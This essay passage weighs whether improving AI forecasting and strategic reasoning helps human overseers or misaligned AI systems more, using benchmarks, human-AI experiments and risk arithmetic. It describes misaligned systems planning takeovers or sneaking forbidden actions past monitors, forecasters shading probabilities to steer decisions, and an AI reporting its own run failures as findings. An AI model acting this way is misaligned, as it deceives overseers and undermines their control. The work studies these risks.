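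A linear extrapolation of the scores predicted parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity earlier, in July 2026. If the best system scored about 0.081 at that point, the leading score had fallen by 0.02 in the 17 months since GPT-4.5's release, or roughly 0.014 a year.

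This later figure reflects both general progress and dedicated work, because the best system used a scaffold. In the institute's preliminary results for questions about data series, the top three entries came from Torchcast, which combines commercial models with models it trained itself. Dedicated work might explain why parity came four months earlier than the central projection, but the projection was far too uncertain to tell.

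The trend also can't show that general capability causes better forecasting. Models became better at mathematics, programming and forecasting over the same years, and any two skills that improve every year will look related. AI companies may also have trained some general models on forecasting questions, in which case the trend includes the effect of that training. A stronger test would compare models released at about the same time to see whether those with higher general scores also forecast better.

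### What dedicated work adds and how long it lasts

Estimates of the lead from dedicated work are fairly consistent. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of model progress. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised forecasters, but he did not explain how he got that figure. FutureSearch's lead of 0.011 equals eight months of progress at ForecastBench's overall rate of improvement, but less than four at the faster rate for models that did not see market prices. These comparisons are rough because the question sets differ and FutureSearch's agents could search for information.

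A lead of four to nine months is small enough to support the claim that dedicated work adds little, at least for ordinary forecasting. It is less clear that the lead is disappearing. Metaculus's best simple bot fell in the rankings, which suggests that scaffolds have kept their value, although the number of competitors nearly doubled over the same period.

Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought gives two reasons to expect much of this work to stop mattering within a couple of years. One is the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' repeated experience that methods that take advantage of more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. For example, a developer might program a forecasting system to begin every question by looking up how often similar events have happened. Finnveden expects later systems to do this when it is useful, without a fixed step for it.

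His other reason is that AI companies have huge commercial incentives to build agents that can work for longer and use ordinary software, and to learn how to train models on data that other models produce. These advances will also improve forecasting, and a small project can't compete with that work. Finnveden grants that some of a project's value outlasts its technology, because the people who built an obsolete forecaster may be quicker to improve the next one.

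However, when a large company overtakes a small project, the ability has not arrived by itself. If FutureSearch closed, its competitors would probably serve its customers, and the best AI forecasts would hardly get worse. But those forecasts would lose whatever the whole field contributes if every company stopped working on forecasting. A researcher choosing a job can fairly argue that someone else would do the work, but the fourth premise is about the field's work as a whole.

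Companies also may not invest in every skill on the list. Finnveden could easily imagine them putting continuous effort into forecasting and strategic analysis, or using their models almost entirely for technical research. The startups and the ForecastBench entries from xAI and Google DeepMind show that companies are already investing in forecasting. It is harder to see who would pay for better judgment about decisions whose results nobody will know for ten years.

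### Where general ability has not carried over

The most direct evidence against a simple link comes from science. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. The models had to predict whether each advance would happen by a certain date, which of four methods would achieve it, and when it would appear, and also to propose methods of their own. The table compares an older and a newer OpenAI model on advances made after each model's training data ended.

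| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it would happen (guessing scores 50%) | 51.9% | 49.1% |
| Which method would work (guessing scores 25%) | 53.0% | 79.2% |
| How specific its own proposal was, out of 10 | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| How well its proposal matched what worked, out of 10 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Median error in the predicted date | 26 months late | 6.5 months late |

GPT-5.4 was much better at recognising the right method and wrote far more specific proposals, but it was no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen. Its predicted dates were closer to the actual ones, though part of that improvement may come from its newer training data, which meant it didn't have to predict as far ahead.

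However, the yes-or-no questions may not be a good test of foresight. One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug strengthened pain relief from opioids in mice without increasing effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, reasoning that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. That reasoning would usually be sensible, but Wu and colleagues had based the question on a paper that reported exactly that finding. Many of the questions with a correct answer of "no" were altered versions of real findings, so knowing how often discoveries generally happen was little help in distinguishing real findings from altered ones.

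GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, some of which it had probably read about. If a model does no better when it could have seen the answer, a low score on later advances is weak evidence about its ability to predict.

The questions do seem answerable. When people received the same evidence packets as GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI, they answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. They were told to skip any advance they recognised, but may still have remembered something about the others. The study shows that scientific knowledge can improve a lot without a matching improvement in prediction, but GPT-4o is an old model, and today's best models might do considerably better than the ones tested.

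All six models tended to predict that advances would come later than they did. In another part of the study, the models predicted when AI would reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use on which the best score in April 2026 was 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4% in May, earlier than any of them had predicted. People make this mistake too. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months.

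AI systems can be better at some kinds of forecasting than others. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the conditional questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse at such questions than the best superforecasters. A planner needs answers to conditional questions, so good scores on ordinary ones may overstate how useful a model's forecasts would be to a misaligned system or its overseers.

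Epoch AI has tested something closer to professional judgment by giving models its own employees' work. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing research and writing short reports. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of what Epoch would require of a person. They did best on well-defined work such as coding, and worse at designing informative experiments or interpreting their results.

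*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An AI advising a government could make the same kind of mistake by treating a flaw in its own analysis as a fact about the world.

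The November round included newer models, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's index of general capability, but Fable met 82% of the requirements and Astra met 65%. Models with similar general scores can therefore differ considerably in this kind of work.

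However, the best score rose from 65% to 82% between two reports less than a month apart. If the tasks and grading were comparable, models' professional judgment is improving fast, though it still falls short. Analysing research for Epoch is also quite different from outmanoeuvring an opponent, so a model that is bad at one could still be good at the other.

### Why long-range strategy may lag behind

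Models can learn strategy quickly when they get clear results. Mantell and Stewart describe tests on *Slay the Spire*, a video game in which players build a deck of cards and plan many moves ahead. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of games, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Games at both difficulties ended in a clear win or loss, so developers could measure the models' progress.

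Feedback on long-range decisions is much harder to get. Suppose one method of choosing policies succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. Researchers would need about 194 results from the better method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test, even if they already knew the other method's success rate exactly. A model could play that many games in a day. A government that makes one comparable decision a year, and learns each result five years later, would need nearly two centuries to collect that many results.

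Mathematics is at the other extreme, because a computer can check a formal proof at once, however hard it was to find. In the Forethought essay, Finnveden similarly contrasts building technology with understanding the world, which for him includes forecasting, policy and geopolitical strategy. Understanding usually has weaker feedback and is harder to model mathematically with precision. It also relies more on messy information from many fields, and political bias is more likely to distort it. He admits that all of these differences have exceptions. For example, short-range forecasting has plenty of feedback and has improved quickly.

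Finnveden expects that developers won't have true answers to train on for forecasts more than a year ahead and will depend on human feedback instead. People would have to learn which kinds of argument work on questions that resolve within a year, then hope the same kinds work on ten-year questions. This would be a weak substitute for true answers if long-range questions require different methods. For instance, extrapolating a trend may be the best way to predict next month's chip prices but a poor way to predict the state of an industry after a war.

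Wei Dai, who proposes making AI systems better strategists, thinks they lag behind people in philosophy and long-range strategy because they learn inefficiently. Models need far more examples than people do. Training on enormous amounts of data makes up for this in games, mathematics and coding, where models can surpass people, but examples of philosophy and long-range strategy are scarce. Making models learn as much from each example as people do could fix this, but it would presumably improve them at almost everything, including skills that help them escape control.

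In a comment to an advocate of AI advisers, Dai asked whether AI can gain good judgment in fields with little data without becoming much more capable in general. If it can't, Dai wanted to know how to keep work on judgment from succeeding before people are ready for it in other areas, such as alignment. The advocate agreed that improving judgment faster than general capability would require more efficient learning, a large investment in examples of good reasoning about unclear questions, or extensive scaffolding. The last two could leave a model's general learning ability unchanged, though training on the examples would still make the model a better strategist. Scaffolding wouldn't change the model, but it might not be enough if the model can't tell a good strategic argument from a bad one.

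There may be ways to get more feedback. Finnveden suggests training models only on text from before a certain date, perhaps 30 or even 300 years ago, and testing them on what happened next. Researchers could immediately score 20-year forecasts from a model with a 1990 cutoff, though models with earlier cutoffs would need a lot of artificial text because little text survives from those periods. The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study conditional and causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real election.

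Sparse feedback may matter less than this argument implies. Human strategists also get little feedback on their largest decisions, and learn mostly from history and smaller decisions. Models are trained on more history than any strategist has read. Companies also want agents that can run long projects and negotiate with suppliers, so they will probably train them in some planning and opponent modelling. Such commercial training is least likely to produce good judgment about rare public decisions, such as whether to pause AI development.

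The fourth premise is therefore weak for ordinary forecasting and stronger for long-range strategy. Dedicated work on forecasting seems to make AI systems good at it less than a year sooner. Dedicated work on long-range strategy could speed up that ability by much more if general progress is slow to produce it, and a misaligned system would find it more useful than the ability to forecast elections well.

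### The dilemma for people who build these tools

Suppose dedicated work brings an ability forward by *m* months. During those months, the ability adds *D* to the risk each month by helping misaligned systems, and removes *B* each month by helping people make better decisions. The net reduction in risk is

$$m(B-D)$$

If the ability was coming soon anyway, *m* is small, and so are the added danger and the added benefit. But a smaller *m* doesn't change whether the work is harmful or beneficial overall, which depends on whether *D* or *B* is greater. A company that dismisses the danger of its forecaster because general models will catch up in six months can't consistently claim credit for decades of better government decisions. To claim a lasting benefit, it has to identify something that general progress would not provide.

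The order in which abilities arrive might change. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that this order could matter a great deal if AI starts to automate research and everything speeds up. In the formula, *B* would then be much larger in some months than in others. A six-month lead might matter little in a quiet period but a lot if it covers the months when a company decides whether to let AI systems design their successors. An early forecaster would also be weaker at hacking and research, so a misaligned one could do less with its forecasts. This helps only if people use the extra time, because later models will be stronger at both.

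Dedicated work can also change who uses the ability. Forethought expects that when AI does most of the research, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly, which favours rich companies and governments. In the earlier essay, Finnveden thought it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful forecasting at a similar time, so they could check one another. A project that gives a parliamentary committee the same forecasts as an AI company could be valuable even if it never improves a model.

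Trust is the hardest of the three to speed up. A better model might be released suddenly, but a record of 200 forecasts about events six months away takes at least six months to build. Officials also need time to learn when to rely on a system. If a ministry starts now with an ordinary general model, it can have this record and experience by the time much better models arrive. The record won't transfer perfectly to a new model, but the ministry will at least know how to test that model. This work doesn't change the model, so it adds less to *D* than training a new forecaster would.

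Early trust can also be a problem, because a mediocre tool might become popular first and stay popular out of habit, even after better ones exist. Forethought is not sure that building tools earlier makes this more likely, since some tool will have the advantage of being first whenever people start. It thinks the outcome might even be worse if the developers most worried about undeserved trust held back and left that advantage to others.

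## Whether human overseers or AI systems gain more

The objection's fifth premise is that improving AI forecasting and strategic reasoning adds more danger than protection. These skills may help misaligned systems plan better, but they may also help people make better decisions about AI. The premise therefore depends on whether misaligned systems or people gain more.

### Why people might gain more

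Human overseers have more room to improve, because few ministers or chief executives forecast as well as the best AI systems or consult people who do. An official who relies on newspaper columnists could learn a lot from an $8 AI forecast, while the model that made the forecast gains nothing from it because it could already work out the answer.

This argument doesn't apply to training that makes the model itself a better forecaster. A misaligned system that forecasts worse than the tool could gain from using it, as the official would.

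Overseers have authority, which a misaligned system usually lacks. A company's board can postpone a release and a government can demand more tests, but they may not know when they should. A misaligned system might foresee a crackdown but have no way to prevent it. Foresight should therefore help overseers more than misaligned systems as long as overseers control how AI systems are used. This advantage will shrink if they hand much of that control to AI.

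In the 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden says he thinks most takeover risk, and most of the risk of human extinction, comes from "unforced errors". His view gives a further reason to expect people to gain more, because better information can correct a mistaken belief about the risk but would do little to stop someone who wanted a takeover.

People who understand a danger may still not avoid it. Suppose two companies both believe that releasing a certain kind of model carries a 5% risk of disaster. Each would prefer that neither released one. But each expects the other to go ahead, and thinks that if it held back alone, it would lose the market without making the world much safer. Both release their models, even though neither has made a forecasting error. Better forecasts would help here only if they made an agreement easier to reach, for example by convincing both companies that the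 risk was much higher than 5%.

Accurate information can also make people less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a trial that tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work relevant to biological risk. The median forecaster expected 27% of the people with AI to succeed at three core tasks, but only about 5% did, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their predictions of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and they were probably right to. Finnveden's argument therefore depends on his claim that powerful people currently worry too little about AI takeover.

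### How good an adviser should be

*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025), by Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, argues for building AI systems that can do high-level strategic analysis. People already defer to human intellectuals, who have biases and limited time. Gooen finds it plausible that developers could build an AI that is about twice as good as the best of them and safer to take advice from. People would then be better off, since this adviser would be at least as good as human experts at spotting the dangers of later AI systems.

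Gooen doesn't expect such an adviser to transform the world right away. People would take a long time to trust it, and it might be excellent at setting priorities for safety research without being able to do the technical work. But he thinks an AI a hundred times as good as the best human intellectuals might not be safe, especially if developers reached that level very quickly. He would build the weaker adviser first and use it to help decide what to do next.

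It is hard to know where to stop, because nobody has a scale for measuring how much better one strategist is than another. The plan also requires a pause between the two stages. If AI research speeds up enough for a company to move from the first kind of adviser to the second within months, people will have had little time to build trust in the first.

One commenter on Gooen's post worries that strategic ability will be the last thing an AI needs before it can take over the world, so working on it would help AI reach that point sooner. The commenter would prefer a more passive AI that checks knowledge, as academia does now. Gooen replies that "strategic thinking" covers many skills, which will improve gradually and bring limited benefits. A company with a 10% better strategist might become 5% more effective each year. He also suggests making AI strategists slow and expensive, and giving them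 little agency or power.

Gooen's reply is more convincing for companies than for misaligned systems. Few of a company's thousands of decisions depend on brilliant strategy, but a takeover attempt might depend on one judgment about when to act. Limiting what the AI adviser can do is a sensible precaution, but other developers could still use the same training methods to build an agent.

### How much people improve with AI help

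People usually do better with AI than without it, but often not as well as the AI would do alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

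The gains were larger where the AI was better at the task than the people, which supports the idea that weaker forecasters have more to gain. They were also larger when people and AI divided the work. However, these are correlations across very different experiments, and AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, which the researchers checked only lightly.

The best-known experiment on forecasting is the one behind the 24–28% improvement that Metaculus cites. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave people one of two assistants. One was instructed to advise like a superforecaster, and the other was designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Both made people more accurate. When the researchers excluded one unusual question, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

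The bad adviser helped a surprising amount. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the experiment doesn't show why. Perhaps the assistant supplied useful facts along with its bad judgment. Either way, overseers can't conclude that their adviser is good just because their forecasts improved. Schoenegger and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that less skilled forecasters gained more than skilled ones, so the officials who most need help may not benefit most.

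A smaller, more recent experiment suggests that the benefit depends heavily on how people use the AI. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had people in Berkeley forecast open Polymarket questions with or without help from one of four language models. The models also answered the questions alone.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score (lower is better) |
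|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 0.055 |

The people who used AI to check their guesses did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. According to Ming, they used the model to reinforce what they already thought. The 42 people who had AI averaged about 0.136, gaining only about an eighth of the improvement they would have got by letting an average model answer for them.

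This was a pilot study, and Ming sorted people into the three groups afterwards. The nine who reasoned well with the AI were also more curious, more aware of their own fallibility and better at taking other people's perspectives, so they might have done well however they used it. Still, the result gives reason to worry about officials who consult an AI only after making up their minds.

AI can also make people forecast worse. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to predict Nvidia's share price. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to colleagues instead became more cautious and more accurate. The experiment covered only one company's shares, and ChatGPT has improved a great deal since, but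 the participants were much more like the decision-makers who matter here than students are.

Results from medicine show how much a tool's design can matter. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also did not account for overlap between the AI's information and their own, so they could count the same evidence twice.

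*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a better result from a tool that works differently. In 15 clinics in Nairobi, the tool checked clinicians' work and alerted them only when it found a possible error. Over 39,849 patient visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The clinics had to actively encourage clinicians to use it. The equivalent for decisions about AI would be a tool that warns a company about a specific mistake in its release plan. Such a warning may be easier to use than a probability, which managers have to combine with their own views.

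Overseers often need to know what effect a policy would have. Researchers can score forecasts of a treatment's average effect against the results of randomised trials. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) did this with 3,068 effects from 39 papers and found that more capable models seemed to forecast better. The paper describes considerable scope for AI forecasts to inform decisions, because officials often have no trial to consult, and a forecast then only has to be more accurate than a human guess. Such forecasts might help a regulator choose between two kinds of safety inspection, but they are less likely to help with a decision that has no precedent, such as whether to let AI systems design their successors.

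### Will anyone listen?

The people in these experiments had agreed to consult an AI. Real decision-makers can ignore it, and Gooen expects many of them to. He writes that forecasting organisations have struggled to produce estimates that matter to a decision, and that people often ignore the ones that do. When leaders decide badly, the cause is often a conflict of interest or stubbornness, and somebody has usually already recommended the right choice. Gooen also thinks strategy is only a small part of what makes organisations succeed, so improving a company's strategy by 20% might raise its profits by only 0.5%.

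Some of these limits apply to misaligned systems too. A system with a brilliant plan still has to carry it out, and an obvious plan may be nearly as good. But a misaligned system can act on its own forecast at once, without having to convince a board or a minister who dislikes the answer.

Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that AI forecasters can already bet on hundreds of prediction markets every week, while a human may spend hours finding one mispriced market and working out what to bet. He calls AI forecasting "a straight win", unlike most forms of AI, but doubts it will do much for public policy, because governments already adopt policies that hardly any expert supports and clever people post false claims online that an AI could correct in a moment.

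Alexander himself ignored the forecasters. He asked two of them about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, which his own movement is spending heavily to achieve, and they put the chances at 1% and 2.2%. He decided the question was probably too unusual for them and kept hoping for a treaty. He may be right, since AI experts have sometimes predicted AI better than superforecasters have. But a company could use the same argument to dismiss an unwelcome forecast about its new model.

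The record of human forecasting is not encouraging either. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, says effective altruist donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving any important decision. In the comments, a forecaster from the Swift Centre replies that the centre has advised leading AI companies and a British minister's team. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute says the institute's work has informed AI companies' policies on when to build more powerful models. Both say much of the detail is confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the decisions improved.

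Part of the problem may be that forecasters answer the wrong questions. At a conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute said that researchers should start from what policymakers want to know, not from the academic literature. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, quotes the superforecaster Michael Story on Britain's response to COVID-19. According to Story, the prime minister's adviser Dominic Cummings said that some of the most useful material he received explained what was going on, rather than forecasting what would happen, and helped people think about their options.

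It is hard to compare how much human overseers and misaligned AI systems would gain from better forecasting and strategic reasoning. Forecasts of elections or prices would add little to a misaligned system's power, but they may also be of little use to a government minister. A minister might get more from a tool that explains what each rival government wants and how it would respond to a new law, but building that tool requires more of the skills that a misaligned system could use.

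AI forecasts may still be easier to accept than human ones. Finnveden notes that people already measure AI performance with numbers, so scoring an AI's probabilities requires no cultural change. Alexander thinks the public will more readily believe a precise figure such as 11% if it comes from a machine, and may suspect the machine less of political bias. Forethought notes in the 2026 design sketches that a tool also needs someone inside the organisation willing to stake their reputation on it. Such a person will probably be easier to find before the tool has contradicted anyone important. Finnveden similarly expects people to be keener on a new forecasting method while they still assume it will agree with them.

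Overseers can also reduce the delay between forecast and action. A company could commit to pausing a release automatically if the forecast risk exceeds a certain level. At the Harvard conference, Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said she wanted a human to remain responsible before anyone carries out a consequential decision. An automatic pause is compatible with this because a person would still decide whether to resume. However, the rule would give a dishonest forecaster more influence.

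AI systems also don't always act on what they predict. Older language models sometimes predicted an opponent's move in rock-paper-scissors but failed to play the move that would beat it. However, developers are working hard to make AI agents better at acting on the information they have, and nobody is making a comparable effort to help government ministers do the same.

### The break-even point

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that people deploy a misaligned system with a real opportunity to act against them, and a 50% chance that it succeeds if they do. The risk is then 10%. If better forecasting and strategy raise the system's chance of success to 55%, people would have to reduce the chance of such a deployment to below about 18.2% (0.10 ÷ 0.55) for the risk to fall.

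Suppose that good advice would prevent one in five of these dangerous deployments if everyone followed it. The chance of deployment would fall to 16% and the risk to 8.8%. But if decision-makers followed the advice only a fifth of the time, the chance of deployment would fall only to 19.2%, and the risk would rise to about 10.6%. They would have to follow it about 45% of the time to keep the risk from rising.

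The risk is higher if people adopt the tools slowly. Suppose the misaligned system's chance of success is 55% from the start, while the share of dangerous deployments that people prevent rises steadily from zero to one in five over two years. For the first 11 months, the risk would be above the 10% expected without the tools. If deployment decisions were spread evenly over the two years, the average risk would be 9.9%, only slightly lower than without the tools.

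In general, if the system's chance of success rises by a proportion *g*, people must prevent more than this share of dangerous deployments:

$$\frac{g}{1+g}$$

With the same starting figures, this gives:

| Chance of success rises from 50% to | Deployment must fall from 20% to below | Share of dangerous deployments people must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 18.2% | 9% |
| 62.5% | 16% | 20% |
| 75% | 13.3% | 33% |
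| 100% | 10% | 50% |

The original chance of deployment doesn't affect the last column. The original chance of success matters only because it limits how far that chance can rise. A 50% chance can at most double, but a 5% chance could rise twentyfold, and people would then have to prevent 95% of dangerous deployments to break even.

The calculation doesn't account for overseers using the same tools after deployment, for example to predict which safety measures will fail. If doing so limited the system's chance of success to 52%, the chance of deployment would have to fall to 19.2% to keep the risk at 10%.

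If Finnveden is right that calibrated beliefs would more than halve the risk, forecasting tools would need only about a fifth of that effect to outweigh a rise in the chance of success from 50% to 55%. That seems achievable, but nobody knows how many dangerous deployments would come from mistaken beliefs and how many from competition between companies that understood the risk. The experiments on AI assistance show that people can improve, but not how often a company's leaders would follow advice that cost them money.

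The increase in a misaligned system's chance of success is just as uncertain, but researchers could learn something about it by having an AI agent try to sneak a forbidden action past human monitors. They could run this exercise with neither side using a forecasting tool, only the agent using it, only the monitors using it, and both using it. If the agent succeeded more often when both sides had the tool than when neither did, this would support the fifth premise. The exercise would not measure whether better forecasts prevent dangerous deployments, which is where Finnveden expects people to gain most.

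Until someone runs such tests, the fifth premise is hardest to defend for tools that forecast world events. These tools probably add little to a misaligned system's chance of success, and even modest use by overseers could outweigh that. The premise is more plausible for training that teaches a model to predict and outmanoeuvre the people watching it. Such training could raise the system's chance of success much more, and a board deciding whether to delay a release has little need for a model with that skill.

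## Whether the forecaster itself can be trusted

Overseers benefit from AI forecasts only if the forecasts are honest, and a good score on past questions doesn't guarantee that. When a forecast can change the outcome, the forecaster may score best by reporting a probability that differs from its own estimate. A misaligned forecaster could also give accurate forecasts on scored questions and mislead people on the rest.

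### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a struggling company will go bankrupt this year. The higher the forecast, the more suppliers refuse the company credit. If the AI announces a probability *p*, the true chance of bankruptcy becomes 0.2 + 0.4*p*. Only one announcement is then correct:

$$p = 0.2 + 0.4p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

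This is the self-consistent forecast, also called a fixed point. But it does not get the best Brier score. The expected score is

$$(0.2+0.4p)(1-p)^2 + (0.8-0.4p)\,p^2 = 0.2 + 0.2p^2$$

Lower is better, so the AI does best by announcing 0%:

| Announced probability | True chance that results | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.222 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.250 |
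| 100% | 60% | 0.400 |

Announcing 0% when the true chance is 20% adds 0.04 to the AI's expected penalty. But an event with a 20% chance is easier to predict than one with a 33% chance. The lowest penalty even an honest forecaster can expect is 0.16 for the first and 0.222 for the second, so the AI's total of 0.20 is still better than honest forecasting would achieve on the second.

The false forecast happens to help this company. If the chance of bankruptcy were 0.4 + 0.4*p* instead, the self-consistent forecast would be 67%, but the AI would score best by announcing 100%, which would raise the chance to 80%. The score rewards the AI for making the outcome more predictable, whether or not the outcome is good.

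Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a repeating cycle in which developers fit a model to the world and the world then shifts in response. For example, a bank's customers may change their finances to improve the rating a credit-scoring program gives them.

A forecaster that ignores its own influence can still end up honest. If it announces 0% and sees that 20% of such companies fail, it will announce 20% next time. The failure rate then rises to 28%, so it announces 28%, then about 31%, gradually approaching 33.3%. Researchers call this end point performatively stable. Announcing 0% is performatively optimal, because it gives the best score when the forecaster accounts for its influence. The danger therefore depends on whether the forecaster does so.

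Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the incentive is much worse. A newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announced 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run would match its forecast. But under the paper's formula, the AI gets its best expected Brier score, 0.054 (lower is better), by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run about 95% likely. Among forecasts that leave the bank fairly safe, the best is about 3%, with an expected score of 0.078.

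Calibration wouldn't reveal the problem in such a case. An AI would be perfectly calibrated whether it always said 90% or always said 10% about banks like this one, but far more banks would fail if it said 90%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves a related result, that a predictor can meet a demanding standard of calibration while maximizing its own expected loss.

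A different scoring rule can only partly fix this. For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, if the forecast's influence is limited. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained on one might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to the truth.

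### Where the problem arises today

In most current training, a model would gain nothing by trying to steer events, because the outcomes are already fixed. OpenForecaster and AlphaBet learned from events that were over before training began. In Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues store each outcome where the model can't see it, and no forecast can change it.

Live training is different in principle, because the events are still open when the model makes its forecasts. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a model about 500 questions each evening, collects the answers the next evening and then updates the model. In practice, the model has little chance to influence outcomes such as the highest temperature in Dallas, and its forecasts have no effect on events unless someone acts on them. Developers who train on live questions should therefore keep the forecasts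 private until the events resolve.

Training on past events doesn't determine how a model will behave once people start using its forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the risks of using powerful predictors, points out that historical data gives a model no reason either to consider or to ignore its own influence, because its forecasts couldn't have affected those events. However, the data includes people reasoning about how predictions affect events, and the model might learn to reason the same way about its own predictions. If asked about share prices, it could predict a fall that then happens because the forecast leads people to sell.

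A model can make self-fulfilling forecasts without planning to. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists economic competition as one possible cause. If one company's forecasts tend to come true because its customers act on them, the company will look more accurate than its rivals and may win their customers, even if nobody there intended to influence anything.

Forethought thinks AI forecasters would have to be "very trusted indeed" before forecasts that influence their own outcomes became a serious issue, which would leave plenty of time to find a solution. That is plausible for public forecasts, but a forecaster needs only one board's trust to strongly influence whether a company releases a model.

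Suppose the company pauses any release if its AI adviser puts the chance of a serious incident this year above 10%. The adviser estimates that the chance is 2% if the company goes ahead and zero if it pauses. An honest forecast of 2% has an expected Brier score of 0.0196. If the adviser forecasts 11% instead, the company pauses, no incident follows, and the score is 0.0121. Lower Brier scores are better, so the adviser does better by exaggerating the risk and stopping a fairly safe release. This error is a cautious one, but after several false alarms the board might start to ignore the adviser's warnings.

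### Asking "what if" instead

The company could avoid this by asking how likely an incident is *if* it releases the model. The adviser's answer may affect whether the company releases the model, but not what would happen if it did. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a Covid-19 example in which a forecast of many cases leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads it to do nothing, so many occur. Either forecast is wrong, but a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it.

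Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to mislead, because people can score only the forecast for the option they choose. Hudson explains this with an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. Suppose an official is choosing between two safety policies, one with a 50% chance of working and the other with a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the official picks the first, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If it says the first policy has only a 20% chance, the official picks the second, and its expected score is 0.1875. Lying about the first policy therefore improves the forecaster's expected score and halves the chance of success.

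Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each by how much better it does than the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the official towards the more predictable policy, because that makes the task easier for its rivals too. If one forecaster lies about the better policy, another can score better by telling the truth. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which real ones don't. In small simulations, though, this kind of training removed manipulation that models had already learned, and it worked faster than taking away the reward for manipulation.

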